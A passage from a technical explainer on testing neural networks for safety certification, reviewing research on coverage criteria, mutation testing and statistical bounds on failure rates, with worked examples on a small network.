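Li and colleagues argued in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) that the early results were due to adversarial search rather than coverage. In a preliminary study, they found adversarial examples throughout the space that the criteria divide up, while natural images were very sparse in it. A tool built to look for adversarial examples will therefore find them whether or not it raises coverage. Guo and colleagues report that the same study found no significant correlation between coverage and the misclassification rate on natural inputs.

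*Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) recounts the argument that these criteria are too coarse for adversarial inputs, because one section of a neuron's range can contain both adversarial examples and correctly labelled images. A passing test in a section is therefore weak evidence that the network handles other inputs in that section correctly. The criteria are also said to be too fine for natural errors, which are so rare that most sections may contain none.

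*Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared DeepHunter with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that ignores coverage. PGD repeatedly changes an image in the direction that most increases the network's error, while keeping the image within a permitted distance of the original. PGD was more effective than DeepHunter. Yan and colleagues also retrained networks on DeepHunter's images and found that the networks' quality did not consistently improve as coverage increased.

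Yang and colleagues extended this study to more datasets, network designs and rival methods in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). According to Guo and colleagues, Yang's team confirmed both results. The team also found that retraining on the inputs from one method did not fix the errors the other method had exposed.

That last result is a reason to keep using fuzzers. DeepHunter can rotate, blur or shift an image, while PGD makes small changes to individual pixels, so the two may expose different weaknesses. But that benefit would come from the fuzzer's range of alterations, which a tester could apply without measuring coverage.

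### A hundred networks

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019) compared coverage with robustness across 100 image classifiers in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*. They trained 25 networks, 14 on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 11 on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each network with three methods and retrained it separately on each resulting set of adversarial examples, which produced 75 more networks. The experiment took over 6,100 hours of GPU time.

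They measured robustness in two ways. One was an upper limit on the network's Lipschitz constant, which they calculated from its weights. The other was the CLEVER score, a statistical estimate of how far an image must change before its label changes. A robust network has a low Lipschitz constant and a high CLEVER score.

To compare these with coverage, Dong and colleagues used Kendall's rank correlation. It takes every pair of networks and checks whether the two measures rank them in the same order. Ignoring ties,

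τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) ÷ all pairs

τ ranges from −1, when one ranking reverses the other, to 1, when they agree completely. A value of −0.2 means that the rankings agree on 40% of pairs and disagree on 60%. For neuron coverage and the CLEVER scores, τ was between −0.16 and −0.29, so networks with higher neuron coverage tended to be slightly less robust on this measure. Neuron coverage had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant. Of the other criteria, only upper-boundary coverage correlated positively with robustness, and that correlation was weak and appeared only on CIFAR-10.

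This comparison doesn't test the main claim for coverage. Dong and colleagues ran the same test images through every network in a dataset, so they asked whether a network is more robust if a fixed suite activates more of its neurons. A tester, however, has one network and needs to choose between suites. Testing a network well also doesn't by itself make the network more robust.

Dong and colleagues' retraining results are more relevant, because several tools use generated tests to improve networks. When they added the adversarial examples to the test set, the gain in coverage didn't predict how much retraining improved robustness. The one exception was top-m coverage on CIFAR-10, where the correlation was negative. They point out that fixing a bug in a program changes the faulty code, whereas retraining can produce a rather different network with new weaknesses. Some correlations also reversed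 between families of networks, so results from one design may not carry over to another.

### Making coverage the goal

Harel-Canada and colleagues more directly tested coverage as a goal for generating tests. They modified PGD and another standard attack by adding a term that spreads activity more evenly over the neurons in each layer, which raises neuron coverage. By varying the strength of this term, the layers it acted on and other settings, they produced 2,095 test suites with more than 200,000 images. They used four classifiers for digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two networks that steer a car.

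They then compared neuron coverage with three properties of each suite:

- Defect detection is the share of images on which the attack succeeded.
- Naturalness is a score for how closely the images resemble real photographs, calculated automatically.
- Impartiality measures how evenly the network's answers are spread over the labels. It is 1 if every label appears equally often and 0 if only one appears. With two labels in the ratio 90 to 10, it is 0.47.

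For each property, they report 64 correlations with neuron coverage:

| Property | Strong positive correlation | Negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | 2 | 33 |
| Naturalness | 1 | 44 |
| Impartiality | 3 | 21 |

Impartiality is lost because images of some classes activate more neurons than others, so a search for coverage pushes images towards those classes.

The loss of defect detection probably resembles what happened in DeepXplore. An attack can change an image only slightly, and if part of that change goes into activating more neurons, less is left for fooling the network. The loss is good evidence against making neuron coverage a goal when generating adversarial tests. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to measure a suite collected for other reasons, such as a set of road images. Harel-Canada and colleagues stress that they found correlations, not causes,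 and don't claim that neuron coverage is useless.

### Size, labels and saturation

A larger suite usually has higher coverage and finds more failures, so in an experiment that compares suites of different sizes, the two will usually rise together even if coverage itself is unrelated to finding faults. Comparing suites of equal size avoids this problem. Guo and colleagues describe a 2024 study by another team, also led by a researcher named Yan, that kept suite size constant and varied the share of adversarial examples. Surprise coverage rose with that share, but coverage under criteria based on neuron outputs did not.

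Like many others, that study treats adversarial examples as the faults to find. This suits a developer concerned about attacks. For a camera on an aircraft, failures in glare or rain may matter far more, and a coverage criterion that responds to adversarial noise may not respond to them. A correlation between coverage and faults therefore applies only to the kind of fault the researchers counted.

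Some of the counted faults may not be faults. Riccio and colleagues (2023) had people and automatic tools inspect the outputs of several test generators. Guo and colleagues report that the images were often acceptable inputs but frequently no longer matched their original labels. If a generator distorts a 4 until it looks like a 9 and the network classifies it as a 9, the experiment counts a failure even though the network is right. A tool that makes larger changes to raise coverage could appear better at finding faults for this reason alone. Automatic checks mostly agreed with the human judgements but were less reliable on complex datasets.

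Saturation can do the opposite and hide a real relationship, because once every suite scores close to 100%, the score can't separate good suites from bad ones. Pei and colleagues reached 100% neuron coverage from nine starting images of digits and from 35 photographs, although they left out the fully connected layers, where some neurons are very hard to activate. Dong and colleagues suggest saturation as one reason for the weak correlations they found.

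A higher activation threshold delays saturation. When Pei and colleagues rescaled outputs to run from 0 to 1 and required more than 0.75, all 10,000 MNIST test images together covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network. At the same threshold, a test set of PDF files covered 100%, so scores from different tasks aren't comparable.

Neuron coverage responds to the variety of classes in a test suite, but a tester can measure that variety by counting the classes, without looking at any neurons. Pei and colleagues found that two images of digits each activated about 84 neurons in one network, with 74 in common if they showed the same digit but only 46 if they showed different digits. Yan and colleagues (2024) found that neuron and multisection coverage rise as a suite includes more classes, especially when it has few to begin with.

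### Newer criteria

Of the older criteria, surprise coverage has the best results. Besides the study with equal-sized suites, Guo and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues (2024), who found that surprise coverage indicated errors on inputs of the same kind as the training data better than criteria based on neuron outputs did. Indicating these natural errors matters more for certification than responding to adversarial examples. But surprise coverage hardly changed with the number of classes in the suite, so a high score doesn't show that the tests include every class.

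Other researchers have tried to connect the objectives more closely to a network's decisions. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) works out how important the parts of each layer are and uses this to judge whether a test set varies in meaningful ways. The criterion was evaluated partly with adversarial examples, so the doubt about what counts as a fault applies here too. Causal coverage uses statistical tests of independence to find neurons that influence one another. Its developers showed that it responds to the mix of classes in suites of equal size, which tests variety, not fault detection.

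Input domain coverage is computed from the test images instead of the tested network's neurons. A second network, trained to compress images into a few features, reduces each test to its feature values, and the criterion counts the combinations of values that the suite includes. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) note in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”*, a critical review of coverage criteria, that this criterion correlates strongly with fault detection.

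Their main target is neural coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. NLC has no thresholds. It measures how widely the outputs in a layer vary over the test suite and how they vary together. For a layer with m neurons,

layer score = (sum of the absolute covariances of all pairs of neurons) ÷ m²

Each neuron is also paired with itself, which gives its variance, and the total is the sum over the layers. Yuan and colleagues listed eight requirements for a coverage criterion, including that it consider the distribution of outputs and have no settings for a tester to choose. NLC was the only criterion to meet all eight, and it outperformed the others in their experiments.

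Kim and colleagues object that NLC isn't a coverage criterion, because adding tests can lower it. If a neuron outputs 10 and −10 on two tests, the variance of its outputs is 100. Adding two tests on which it outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, even though the larger suite finds at least as many faults.

In the small network, this could make a tester miss a real failure. With the tests (0, 1) and (1, 0), the layer containing p, q and r scores 17.4. Adding the test (0.2, 1), which violates the robustness requirement, reduces the score to 12.8 because the neuron values it produces lie between those of the other two tests. The first layer's score also falls.

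In such cases, Yuan and colleagues update the score only when a test raises it and ignore the other tests. In the small network, their rule would exclude the failing input. The rule also makes the score depend on the order of the tests. In the example by Kim and colleagues, the final score is 100 if 10 and −10 come first and 62.5 if 5 and −5 come first. On real networks, they found that the order could reduce the score by up to 10.42%.

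They also question how Yuan and colleagues showed that NLC was better. Because there is no agreed measure of a good suite, Yuan and colleagues assumed that the more diverse of two suites should have higher coverage, and judged each criterion by whether it ranked the suites that way. This comparison favors a criterion built to measure spread, even if it is no better at finding faults.

### Choosing which inputs to label

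Coverage may be more useful for choosing which inputs people should label. A car maker can record millions of road images but can't pay people to label them all, so it needs to find the ones the network probably gets wrong.

Researchers usually measure success by how early the errors appear when inputs are sorted by a score. The standard measure is the average percentage of fault detection. For ten inputs with two errors, it is 0.9 if the errors come first and 0.1 if they come last.

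The main alternative to coverage in these experiments is the network's own uncertainty. One measure of it, DeepGini, is 1 minus the sum of the squared label probabilities. DeepGini is 0.5 if the network gives two labels 50% each, and about 0.02 if it gives one of them 99%. It needs only the network's final output, so it takes much less computation than coverage.

Guo and colleagues report that Weiss and colleagues (2022) found DeepGini better overall than coverage on running time, the ordering of inputs and the benefit of retraining. Ma and colleagues (2021) found that uncertainty measures correlated moderately to strongly with misclassification, and that retraining on the inputs those measures selected improved accuracy more. By contrast, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that a distance-based version of surprise coverage ranked errors earlier than the uncertainty measures did.

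Ranking inputs by the network's uncertainty is the sensible default, since it takes little compute and has more evidence behind it. However, it puts errors the network makes with high confidence at the bottom of the list. Surprise coverage could catch some of these if the inputs look unlike the training data. Neither method gives the network's error rate in service, because both pick inputs that the network is more likely than usual to get wrong.

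### Why no score limits the risk

By May 2025, Guo and colleagues had found 19 empirical studies of coverage-guided testing. They conclude that higher structural coverage doesn't necessarily improve error detection, and that coverage is only weakly linked to robustness and fairness. They also say that too little research has examined how coverage guidance affects test generation, and their tables support this. In 36 papers on test generation, researchers counted the inputs or errors their tools produced, but only eight of the papers Guo and colleagues reviewed examined what coverage guidance itself contributed.

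The correlations that do hold are often fragile. Zhou and colleagues (2025) altered images in ways that should not change a network's answer and counted how often the answer changed. Some coverage criteria correlated with this rate, but the correlations varied with the size of the test suite, the type of alteration and the dataset. Guo and colleagues recommend that new criteria have a stated objective, such as robustness to a certain kind of disturbance, and that researchers agree on standard ways to evaluate them.

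Even a stronger correlation would not be enough to set a pass mark. It could show that a suite with 95% coverage tends to find more failures than one with 80%. But an authority needs to know how often the network will fail after it has passed, which none of these experiments measures.

In the small network, the test suite of (0, 1) and (1, 0) has full neuron coverage under the review's activation rule, yet the network mislabels about 43% of the region within distance 0.2 of (0, 1). Another network could have the same coverage and no failures in that region.

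### Language models

Nearly all of this evidence comes from image classifiers. Guo and colleagues reviewed 89 papers and found that 50 used a network from the LeNet family, which dates from the 1990s and classifies handwritten digits. They describe coverage-guided testing of language models such as the GPT series as largely unexplored.

The amount of computation required is one obstacle. A large model can produce billions of internal values, and most coverage tools recalculate everything whenever the tester adds an input. Guo and colleagues suggest sampling the values or monitoring only the most important parts of the model.

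Language model inputs vary in length, unlike fixed-size images, which makes coverage harder to compare. A language model computes a new set of neuron values for every token. If a neuron counts as covered when any token activates it, one long document may cover more neurons than dozens of short questions. Experimenters would therefore have to compare test suites with equal numbers of tokens as well as equal numbers of prompts.

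Deciding whether a test has passed is harder still, because most questions have many acceptable answers. Guo and colleagues list substitute measures that researchers use when a model generates text, such as how predictable the text is or how closely it matches a reference answer. Neither measure shows that an answer is true or safe.

Tests for misuse have a clearer oracle, since a tester can often judge whether the model refused a request it should refuse. Coverage might help show whether a set of such requests is varied. But if the tester finds the failing requests with a method designed to defeat refusals, the experiment has the same flaw Li and colleagues identified for images. To attribute the failures to coverage, the tester would have to run the same search without it, for the same time and with the same number of requests.

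## Mutation of the model as a check on the tests

A test can activate a neuron without revealing whether that neuron does anything wrong, and a coverage score doesn't distinguish the two cases. Mutation testing looks for this gap directly. The tester copies the program, makes one small deliberate change to the copy, and runs the same tests on this mutant. A test that gives a different result on the mutant kills it, and a mutant that no test kills survives. The suite's score is

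mutation score = number of mutants killed ÷ number of mutants

The mistyped condition in the aviation example, b ≠ 0 instead of b = 0, is a typical mutant. It survives tests 1 and 2, but tests 3 and 4 both kill it. A surviving mutant shows the tester which mistake the suite would have missed, so the tester can write a test for it.

### Why a changed program might stand for a real mistake

Mutation testing rests on two assumptions, which *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) takes from a 1978 paper. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct code, so small changes resemble their mistakes. The second, the coupling effect, is that tests sensitive enough to catch every small fault will also catch larger ones.

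In ordinary software, the coupling effect has good support. *TensorMutation* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2026) cites a study of several Java projects in which the mutation score correlated with the detection of real faults, and a later study that confirmed the link in production systems at Google. The competent programmer hypothesis has weaker support. Ahmed and colleagues had earlier found that even chains of standard mutations fail to reproduce most real faults in conventional programs. This is a limited problem, because an unrealistic mutant is still useful if the tests that kill it also catch real faults.

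Neither assumption carries over automatically to a neural network, as Panichella and Liem argued in *What Are We Really Testing in Mutation Testing for Machine Learning?* (2021). If a developer mislabels some training images or picks a bad learning rate, nearly every weight may come out different. No developer's mistake corresponds to one wrong weight in an otherwise correct network, so the competent programmer hypothesis doesn't apply to a mutant with one changed weight. The coupling effect could still hold, but only experiments can show whether it does.

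### Data, training program or trained model

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, proposed mutating the training data, the training program and the trained model. They mutate the data by duplicating or deleting some training examples, changing labels, adding noise or shuffling the order. They mutate the program by adding or removing a layer or removing activation functions. Both kinds of mutation require retraining the network for every mutant. They mutate the trained model by editing its weights or structure, which requires no further training.

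The same year, Shen and colleagues published MuNN, which mutates only the trained model. The table lists the operators, or types of change, that the two frameworks apply to a trained model.

| Part changed | DeepMutation | MuNN |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | Add random noise to a weight; shuffle the weights entering a neuron | Change a weight; change a bias |
| Neurons | Block a neuron's effect on later layers; invert its activation; swap two neurons in a layer | Delete an input neuron; delete a hidden neuron |
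| Layers | Switch off a layer; add or duplicate one; remove its activation functions | Change the activation function |

Mutating the trained model is attractive because editing a copy of the weights takes so little time that a tester can make thousands of mutants. In the 2026 paper, Ahmed and colleagues cite a comparison on one small digit classifier. The analysis took under 49 minutes with DeepMutation++, a successor to DeepMutation that edits trained models, and over 123 hours with DeepCrime, which retrains the model.

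The objection is that these edits don't resemble any fault that arises in development. *MuFF* (2025), which presents a newer tool of the same kind, acknowledges that people can't interpret such changes to weights and so can't easily connect them to real faults. Ma and colleagues describe their operators as a way to measure the quality of test data, not to simulate human error. This answers the objection only if test sets that score higher are also better at finding real faults.

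### Deleting neurons from the small network

The small network has six hidden neurons. Deleting one at a time, by fixing its output at zero, gives six mutants. The tests are (0, 1), with correct label 2, and (1, 0), with correct label 1.

| Neuron deleted | Label at (0, 1) | Label at (1, 0) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | None, both outputs are 0 | Killed |
| b | 2 | 1 | Survives |
| c | 1 | 1 | Killed |
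| p | 2 | 1 | Survives |
| q | 2 | 1 | Survives |
| r | 1 | 1 | Killed |

The two tests kill three of six mutants, a score of 50%.

No test could kill the mutant without b, because b's output was always zero. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and should leave it out of the count, which would raise the score to three out of five. It is easy to spot here from b's formula, ReLU(−2x₂), but in a large network, showing that a mutant gives the same labels as the original throughout the input space is itself a verification problem. A tester therefore often can't tell whether a mutant survived because the tests are weak or because it is equivalent.

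The mutant without q is not equivalent to the original network. At (0.2, 1), the original network outputs 25.4 and 5.4 and gives label 1, while the mutant outputs 4.4 and 5.4 and gives label 2. On DeepMutation++'s *Robustness Analysis* page, any difference between a network's outputs and its mutant's counts as a kill, so by that rule (0.2, 1) kills this mutant.

But label 2 is the correct answer at (0.2, 1), so the original network violates the robustness requirement there and the mutant satisfies it. Deleting q repairs the network, since the mutant assigns label 2 to every input within 0.2 of (0, 1), apart from a tie at the corner (0.2, 0.8). The kill shows that the test is sensitive to q, but not whether q was useful.

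Ma and colleagues exclude such cases by using only tests that the original network gets right. Their rule removes (0.2, 1) before the mutation analysis begins, and the mutant without q survives. This is a sensible way to measure the remaining tests, but the one test that found a fault contributes nothing to the score.

### DeepMutation's rule and its scores

A large test set kills nearly every mutant, because a single changed answer is enough. In the small network, deleting q changes the label on about 6% of the input square, so 50 random inputs would include at least one such input about 96% of the time. Ma and colleagues therefore count kills by class. A test kills class k of a mutant if the original network correctly assigns it to k and the mutant doesn't. Their score is

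(number of classes killed, summed over all mutants) ÷ (number of mutants × number of classes)

With this version of the score, even a perfect test suite may not reach 100%. The small network has six mutants and two classes, which makes 12 pairs. Deleting c or r can only lose correct answers of label 2, deleting a, p or q can only lose correct answers of label 1, and deleting b loses none. A perfect suite would therefore score 5 out of 12, or 42%. Nobody knows the highest possible score for a real network, so a score of 60% could come from a poor suite or the best one possible.

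Ma and colleagues tried the method on two digit classifiers and one classifier for CIFAR-10. They changed 1% of the weights or neurons at a time, made up to 50 mutants per operator, and discarded any mutant that got more than 20% of the tests wrong. They then compared test sets drawn evenly from all classes with sets of the same size in which about 80% of the images came from one class. The evenly drawn sets had the higher mutation score in every comparison.

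That result was close to guaranteed, because a score that counts classes will fall if the suite contains few examples of most classes. A tester could find the same flaw by counting labels. The average error rate, which is the share of tests that a typical mutant gets wrong, doesn't have this defect. It was also higher for the even sets every time, but the differences were small for mutants of the trained model. With 1,000 test images, the rates were 4.4% against 4.1% and 1.6% against 1.5% on the digit classifiers, and 11.5% against 9.0% on CIFAR-10.

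Ma and colleagues also scored the ordinary test images one class at a time, with a maximum of 10% for each of the ten classes. Adding up their figures gives a total for each network:

| Network | Test accuracy | Mutation score |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier A | 97.0% | 85% |
| Digit classifier B | 98.7% | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 78.3% | 90% |

The two digit classifiers were tested on the same 10,000 images, apart from the few that each gets wrong, yet their scores differ by almost 30 points. The gap probably arises because mutation affects classifier B less, not because of how good the images are as tests, since B's mutants also made far fewer errors on average. The least accurate of the three networks gets the highest score, perhaps because many of its correct answers are correct by only a small margin.

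The same ambiguity affects the advice testers draw from the score. On classifier A, images of the digit 3 had the lowest score, 6.25% out of 10%, and Ma and colleagues conclude that the tests for that digit need strengthening. But the network may instead recognise threes so robustly that small changes to its weights don't change its answers. *DeepMetis* (2021) presents a tool that adds tests to raise a suite's mutation score. On a robust class, such a tool may need very odd inputs to succeed.

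### Killing a mutant when training is random

Training starts from random weights and usually processes the data in random order, so two networks trained on the same data give different answers on some inputs. If a tester mutates the training data and retrains, a changed answer may be unrelated to the mutation. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Mutation Operators for Deep Learning Systems*, Jahangirova and Tonella (2019) point out that the early rules for deciding when a mutant is killed don't account for this. DeepMutation counts a mutant as killed if just one answer changes. MuNN measures the drop in accuracy but sets no threshold for a kill, and retraining the unmutated network may also lower accuracy.

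They proposed a statistical rule instead. The tester trains the original and the mutant several times each, and counts the mutant as killed only if their accuracies differ by more than chance would explain. They applied this rule to 20 operators and judged 17 potentially useful, but only with carefully chosen settings, because with a poor choice either every test set kills the mutant or none does. They also found that surprise coverage, which compares test inputs with the training data, correlated well with the mutation score. This supports surprise coverage only to the extent that the mutation score is a good guide to finding faults.

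In *DeepCrime*, Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella (2021) also addressed how realistic the mutants are. They reviewed three collections of real faults in deep learning programs, drawn from online forums, code repositories and interviews, and left out faults that crash the program, since any test would catch those. From the rest they derived 35 operators and implemented 24. DeepCrime can, for example, mislabel or delete part of the training data, lower the learning rate, or swap the loss function (the measure of error that training is meant to reduce), and it then retrains the network.

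DeepCrime trains the original and the mutant 20 times each. It counts the mutant as killed if the difference in accuracy is statistically significant at the 5% level and Cohen's d is at least 0.5. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average accuracies divided by the typical spread of the runs. DeepCrime also discards trivial mutants, which on average give a wrong answer on at least 90% of the training inputs that the original gets right. The mutant without neuron a is trivial if the inputs are spread evenly over the square, because it gives about 94% of them a different label from the original.

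The score compares the test set with the training data, to which the network should be most sensitive. Suppose the training data kills every mutant made by deleting more than 5% of the examples, up to a maximum of 99%, but the test set kills only those made by deleting 25% or more. The test set then scores (99 − 25) ÷ (99 − 5) = 79% for that operator. On five systems, Humbatova and colleagues found that DeepCrime distinguished strong test sets from weak ones significantly better than DeepMutation++ did. But the training data would score 100% by this definition, so a developer could get a perfect score by submitting it as the test set, without providing any evidence about new inputs.

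### Killing as a probability

Twenty training runs don't remove the randomness. Tambon, Khomh and Antoniol (2022), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Mutation Testing in Deep Neural Networks*, trained 200 copies of a digit classifier normally and 200 more for each of five mutants with part of the training data deleted. They then repeatedly applied DeepCrime's rule to 20 randomly drawn normal copies and 20 randomly drawn copies of a mutant.

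| Training data deleted | Comparisons that declared a kill |
|---|---|
| None | 6% |
| 3.12% | 13% |
| 9.29% | 45% |
| 12.38% | 47% |
| 18.57% | 85% |
| 30.93% | 100% |

The rule sometimes classifies an unmutated network as a mutant, but its false alarm rate of 6% is roughly what a 5% significance test should produce, so Tambon and colleagues' concern about this is weak. The results in the middle rows of the table are a far more serious problem, because two testers with the same data, program and test set could reach opposite verdicts on the mutant with 9.29% deleted if they trained different copies. With the networks that DeepCrime's developers published, the rule classified that mutant as killed and the one with 12.38% deleted as not killed, although their kill rates in the table are almost equal.

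To fix this, they estimate the probability that a mutant is killed and report how uncertain the estimate is. They repeat the comparison on many random draws and check whether the results look more like those of a mutant that is always killed or one that never is. The verdict can be "likely killed", "likely not killed" or undecided, and it was undecided for both of the disputed mutants. This method requires more training, and training 200 copies per mutant would be infeasible for a network that takes days to train.

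For certification, the choice between the two kinds of mutant also depends on what the applicant wants to show. An applicant who freezes the weights before seeking approval submits one particular network. Evaluating a mutant made by editing those weights requires no statistics, because on a given machine the edit either changes an answer or doesn't. DeepCrime checks whether the tests would expose a mistake in the data or the training program, which requires repeated training.

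### Mutants against real faults

In their 2025 study, Ahmed and colleagues tested the coupling effect for networks. From four public collections they selected 86 real faults that they could reproduce, 19 of them in training data and 67 in training programs. Starting from the corrected version of each, they made mutants with DeepCrime and with DeepMutation++, and trained each version five times. For every test input they recorded how often the faulty or mutated network got it wrong when the corrected one got it right. They call this share the killing probability, and they compared a mutant with a fault in two ways:

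- coupling strength = sum of the smaller of the two probabilities ÷ sum of the mutant's probabilities
- similarity = sum of the smaller of the two probabilities ÷ sum of the larger

Suppose three tests kill a mutant with probabilities 1, 0.4 and 0, and expose the real fault with probabilities 0.6, 0.8 and 0.6. The smaller of the two probabilities for each test add up to 1, the larger to 2.4, and the mutant's to 1.4. Coupling strength is therefore 1/1.4, or 0.71, and similarity is 1/2.4, or 0.42. Coupling strength more closely matches the assumption behind mutation testing, which requires only that tests that kill the mutant also expose the fault.

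The table shows for how many of the 86 faults each method had the highest median. Ahmed and colleagues awarded ties to DeepCrime.

| Method | Coupling strength | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCrime | 56 | 64 |
| DeepMutation++, default settings | 9 | 1 |
| DeepMutation++, settings up to the most aggressive | 21 | 21 |

DeepCrime's advantage was statistically significant on both measures, and the significance tests didn't depend on how the ties were awarded. The absolute values are less impressive. Most DeepCrime operators had a median coupling strength above 0.5 and the best reached about 0.6, while the DeepMutation++ operator that blocks single neurons reached about 0.5. DeepCrime's operators had median similarities of 0.15 to 0.25, and the best DeepMutation++ operator had 0.18. For faults in the training data, similarity was always below 0.4.

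A coupling strength of 0.6 may also be only slightly better than chance. If a real fault makes a network fail on half of all tests, about half of the tests that kill an unrelated mutant will expose that fault too. Retraining clearly brings mutants closer to real faults, but the study doesn't show that a suite that kills most mutants will catch most faults.

In a follow-up paper, Ahmed and colleagues tried to produce realistic mutants without retraining. They collected 25,252 pairs from 71 training programs, each consisting of an original classifier and a DeepCrime mutant of it. They held out nine programs for testing and used pairs from others to train a second network to predict how a given mistake would change the weights. Their tool, TensorMutation, applies the predicted changes directly to a trained model. They compared it with the two older tools on 12 real faults and included a control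 that changed the weights by the same total amount in a random direction.

| Method | Median similarity to the real fault |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random change of the same size | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

TensorMutation was significantly better than DeepMutation++, but not significantly better than DeepCrime or the random changes. The random changes scored close to DeepCrime, so much of a mutant's resemblance to a real fault may come from how far the weights move, regardless of direction. If so, mutants that take little compute to create could be useful, although the size of the random changes was set using TensorMutation's predictions. Twelve faults are too few to be sure. Every method scored zero on two of them because the test sets were so poor, one having only two distinct inputs among its 200. TensorMutation also works only on simple classifiers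 without the image-processing layers that a camera system would need.

### A perfect score on a faulty network

One more test raises the small network's suite to the maximum. At (0.08, 0.6) the outputs are 4.76 and 3.76, so the network gives label 1, which we assume is correct. Deleting p reduces y₁ to 2.4, and deleting q reduces it to 2.36. Either deletion changes the label to 2, so the test kills both remaining mutants. It can do so because it lies close to the boundary between the two labels, where Ma and colleagues expect the most effective tests to lie.

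The three tests now kill every mutant except the equivalent one, and the original network passes all three. But the network still mislabels about 43% of the region within 0.2 of (0, 1). The mutation analysis could not reveal this because it uses the original network as the standard and measures whether the tests can distinguish mutants from it. The suite has no test in the mislabeled part of that region, and the one surviving mutant gives the tester no reason to add one.

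A low score is more useful than a high one, once the tester has ruled out equivalent mutants. If a test set can't distinguish a network from one trained on half the data, the developer has good reason to distrust a pass on those tests. DeepCrime's mutants suit this check best, at least where the network is small enough to retrain many times. A high score removes that particular doubt and can support an argument that the tests are sensitive. Like a coverage score, though, it is not an estimate of how often the network will fail in service, because neither the choice of mutants nor the rule for killing them depends on how common each input is.

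## Statistical evidence from testing and operation

A tester can estimate how often a network will fail in service by drawing test inputs at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs the network will receive in service, and counting the failures. Unlike a coverage or mutation score, this count can be used directly to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate.

### From a clean test run to a failure rate

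Suppose the network fails on a random input with probability p. It then passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If this is below 5% for some value of p, a clean run would be a surprise, so the tester rejects that value. The largest value that survives solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. To claim at most one failure in a thousand, the tester needs ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) tests without a failure, which rounds up to 2,995.

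The 95% describes the test procedure, under which a network that fails on more than one in a thousand inputs has less than a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. The probability that the network being tested is good enough may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

The tester can still support the same claim after a failure, but it takes more tests, 4,742 with one failure and 6,294 with two. These numbers come from the Clopper-Pearson method, which solves the binomial equation exactly. *CORE-RL* (2026), a framework for evaluating control policies learned by trial and error, uses the same method because the usual normal approximation is unreliable when the failure rate is near zero. If no failures occur, the approximation gives an estimate of zero with a margin of error of zero, however few tests were run. The tester must also fix the stopping rule in advance,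 since adding tests until the result looks good would invalidate the stated confidence.

Random testing would quickly have found failures in the small network. It mislabels 43% of the region within 0.2 of (0, 1), so ten random inputs from that region would include a failure 99.6% of the time. At a distance of 0.114, just beyond the limit of its robustness, the network mislabels only about one input in 2,200, and 2,995 random tests would all pass about a quarter of the time. A verifier would correctly report that the robustness property is false, and the tester would correctly report a failure rate below one in a thousand.

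### One failure in a billion hours

If a continuously running system fails at a rate of λ per hour, its chance of running for t hours without a failure is e^(−λt), so the tester needs about 3/λ hours without a failure. For a rate of one failure per billion hours, that is three billion hours, or 342,000 years if only one copy is tested.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined ways to reduce the testing time needed to demonstrate very high reliability. A requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights corresponds to a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Even with 10,000 copies tested at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement doesn't make the testing time practical either. For one experimental program, their model predicted that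 developers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

Running tests faster than real time shortens testing for systems that receive inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a month needs 16 days of testing, while one that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years. They point out that flight control is of the second kind.

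Modern hardware can test a neural network much faster than real time. Three billion hours at ten inputs a second is about 10¹⁴ inputs, which a cluster processing a million inputs a second would finish in three and a half years. But the developer would also need 10¹⁴ independent, correctly labelled inputs. Nobody can collect that many photographs of runways, and if a simulator generates them, the result applies only to the simulated world.

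Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach the same conclusion with Bayesian statistics, which updates a prior belief on the evidence. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, the probability that a system will survive another t hours after running for t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance that the system will fail within the next 1,000. For an even chance of surviving a billion more hours, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

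The requirement is defensible. Littlewood and Strigini note that if a critical system fails at a rate of once per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Designers can set a less demanding reliability target for the network. In the landing analysis by Durand and colleagues, the runway detector is allowed to fail once in 10,000 approaches. Supporting that rate at 95% confidence takes 29,956 tests without a failure, which is expensive but possible. The rest of the safety argument depends on the other parts of the aircraft that check the detector. If the checks miss one bad output in 100,000, multiplying the two rates gives one in a billion, but only if the checks are no more likely to fail when the detector does. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments in which separate teams wrote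 versions of the same program. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. Fog could similarly cause both a runway detector and the camera-based monitor that checks it to fail.

### What driverless cars have shown

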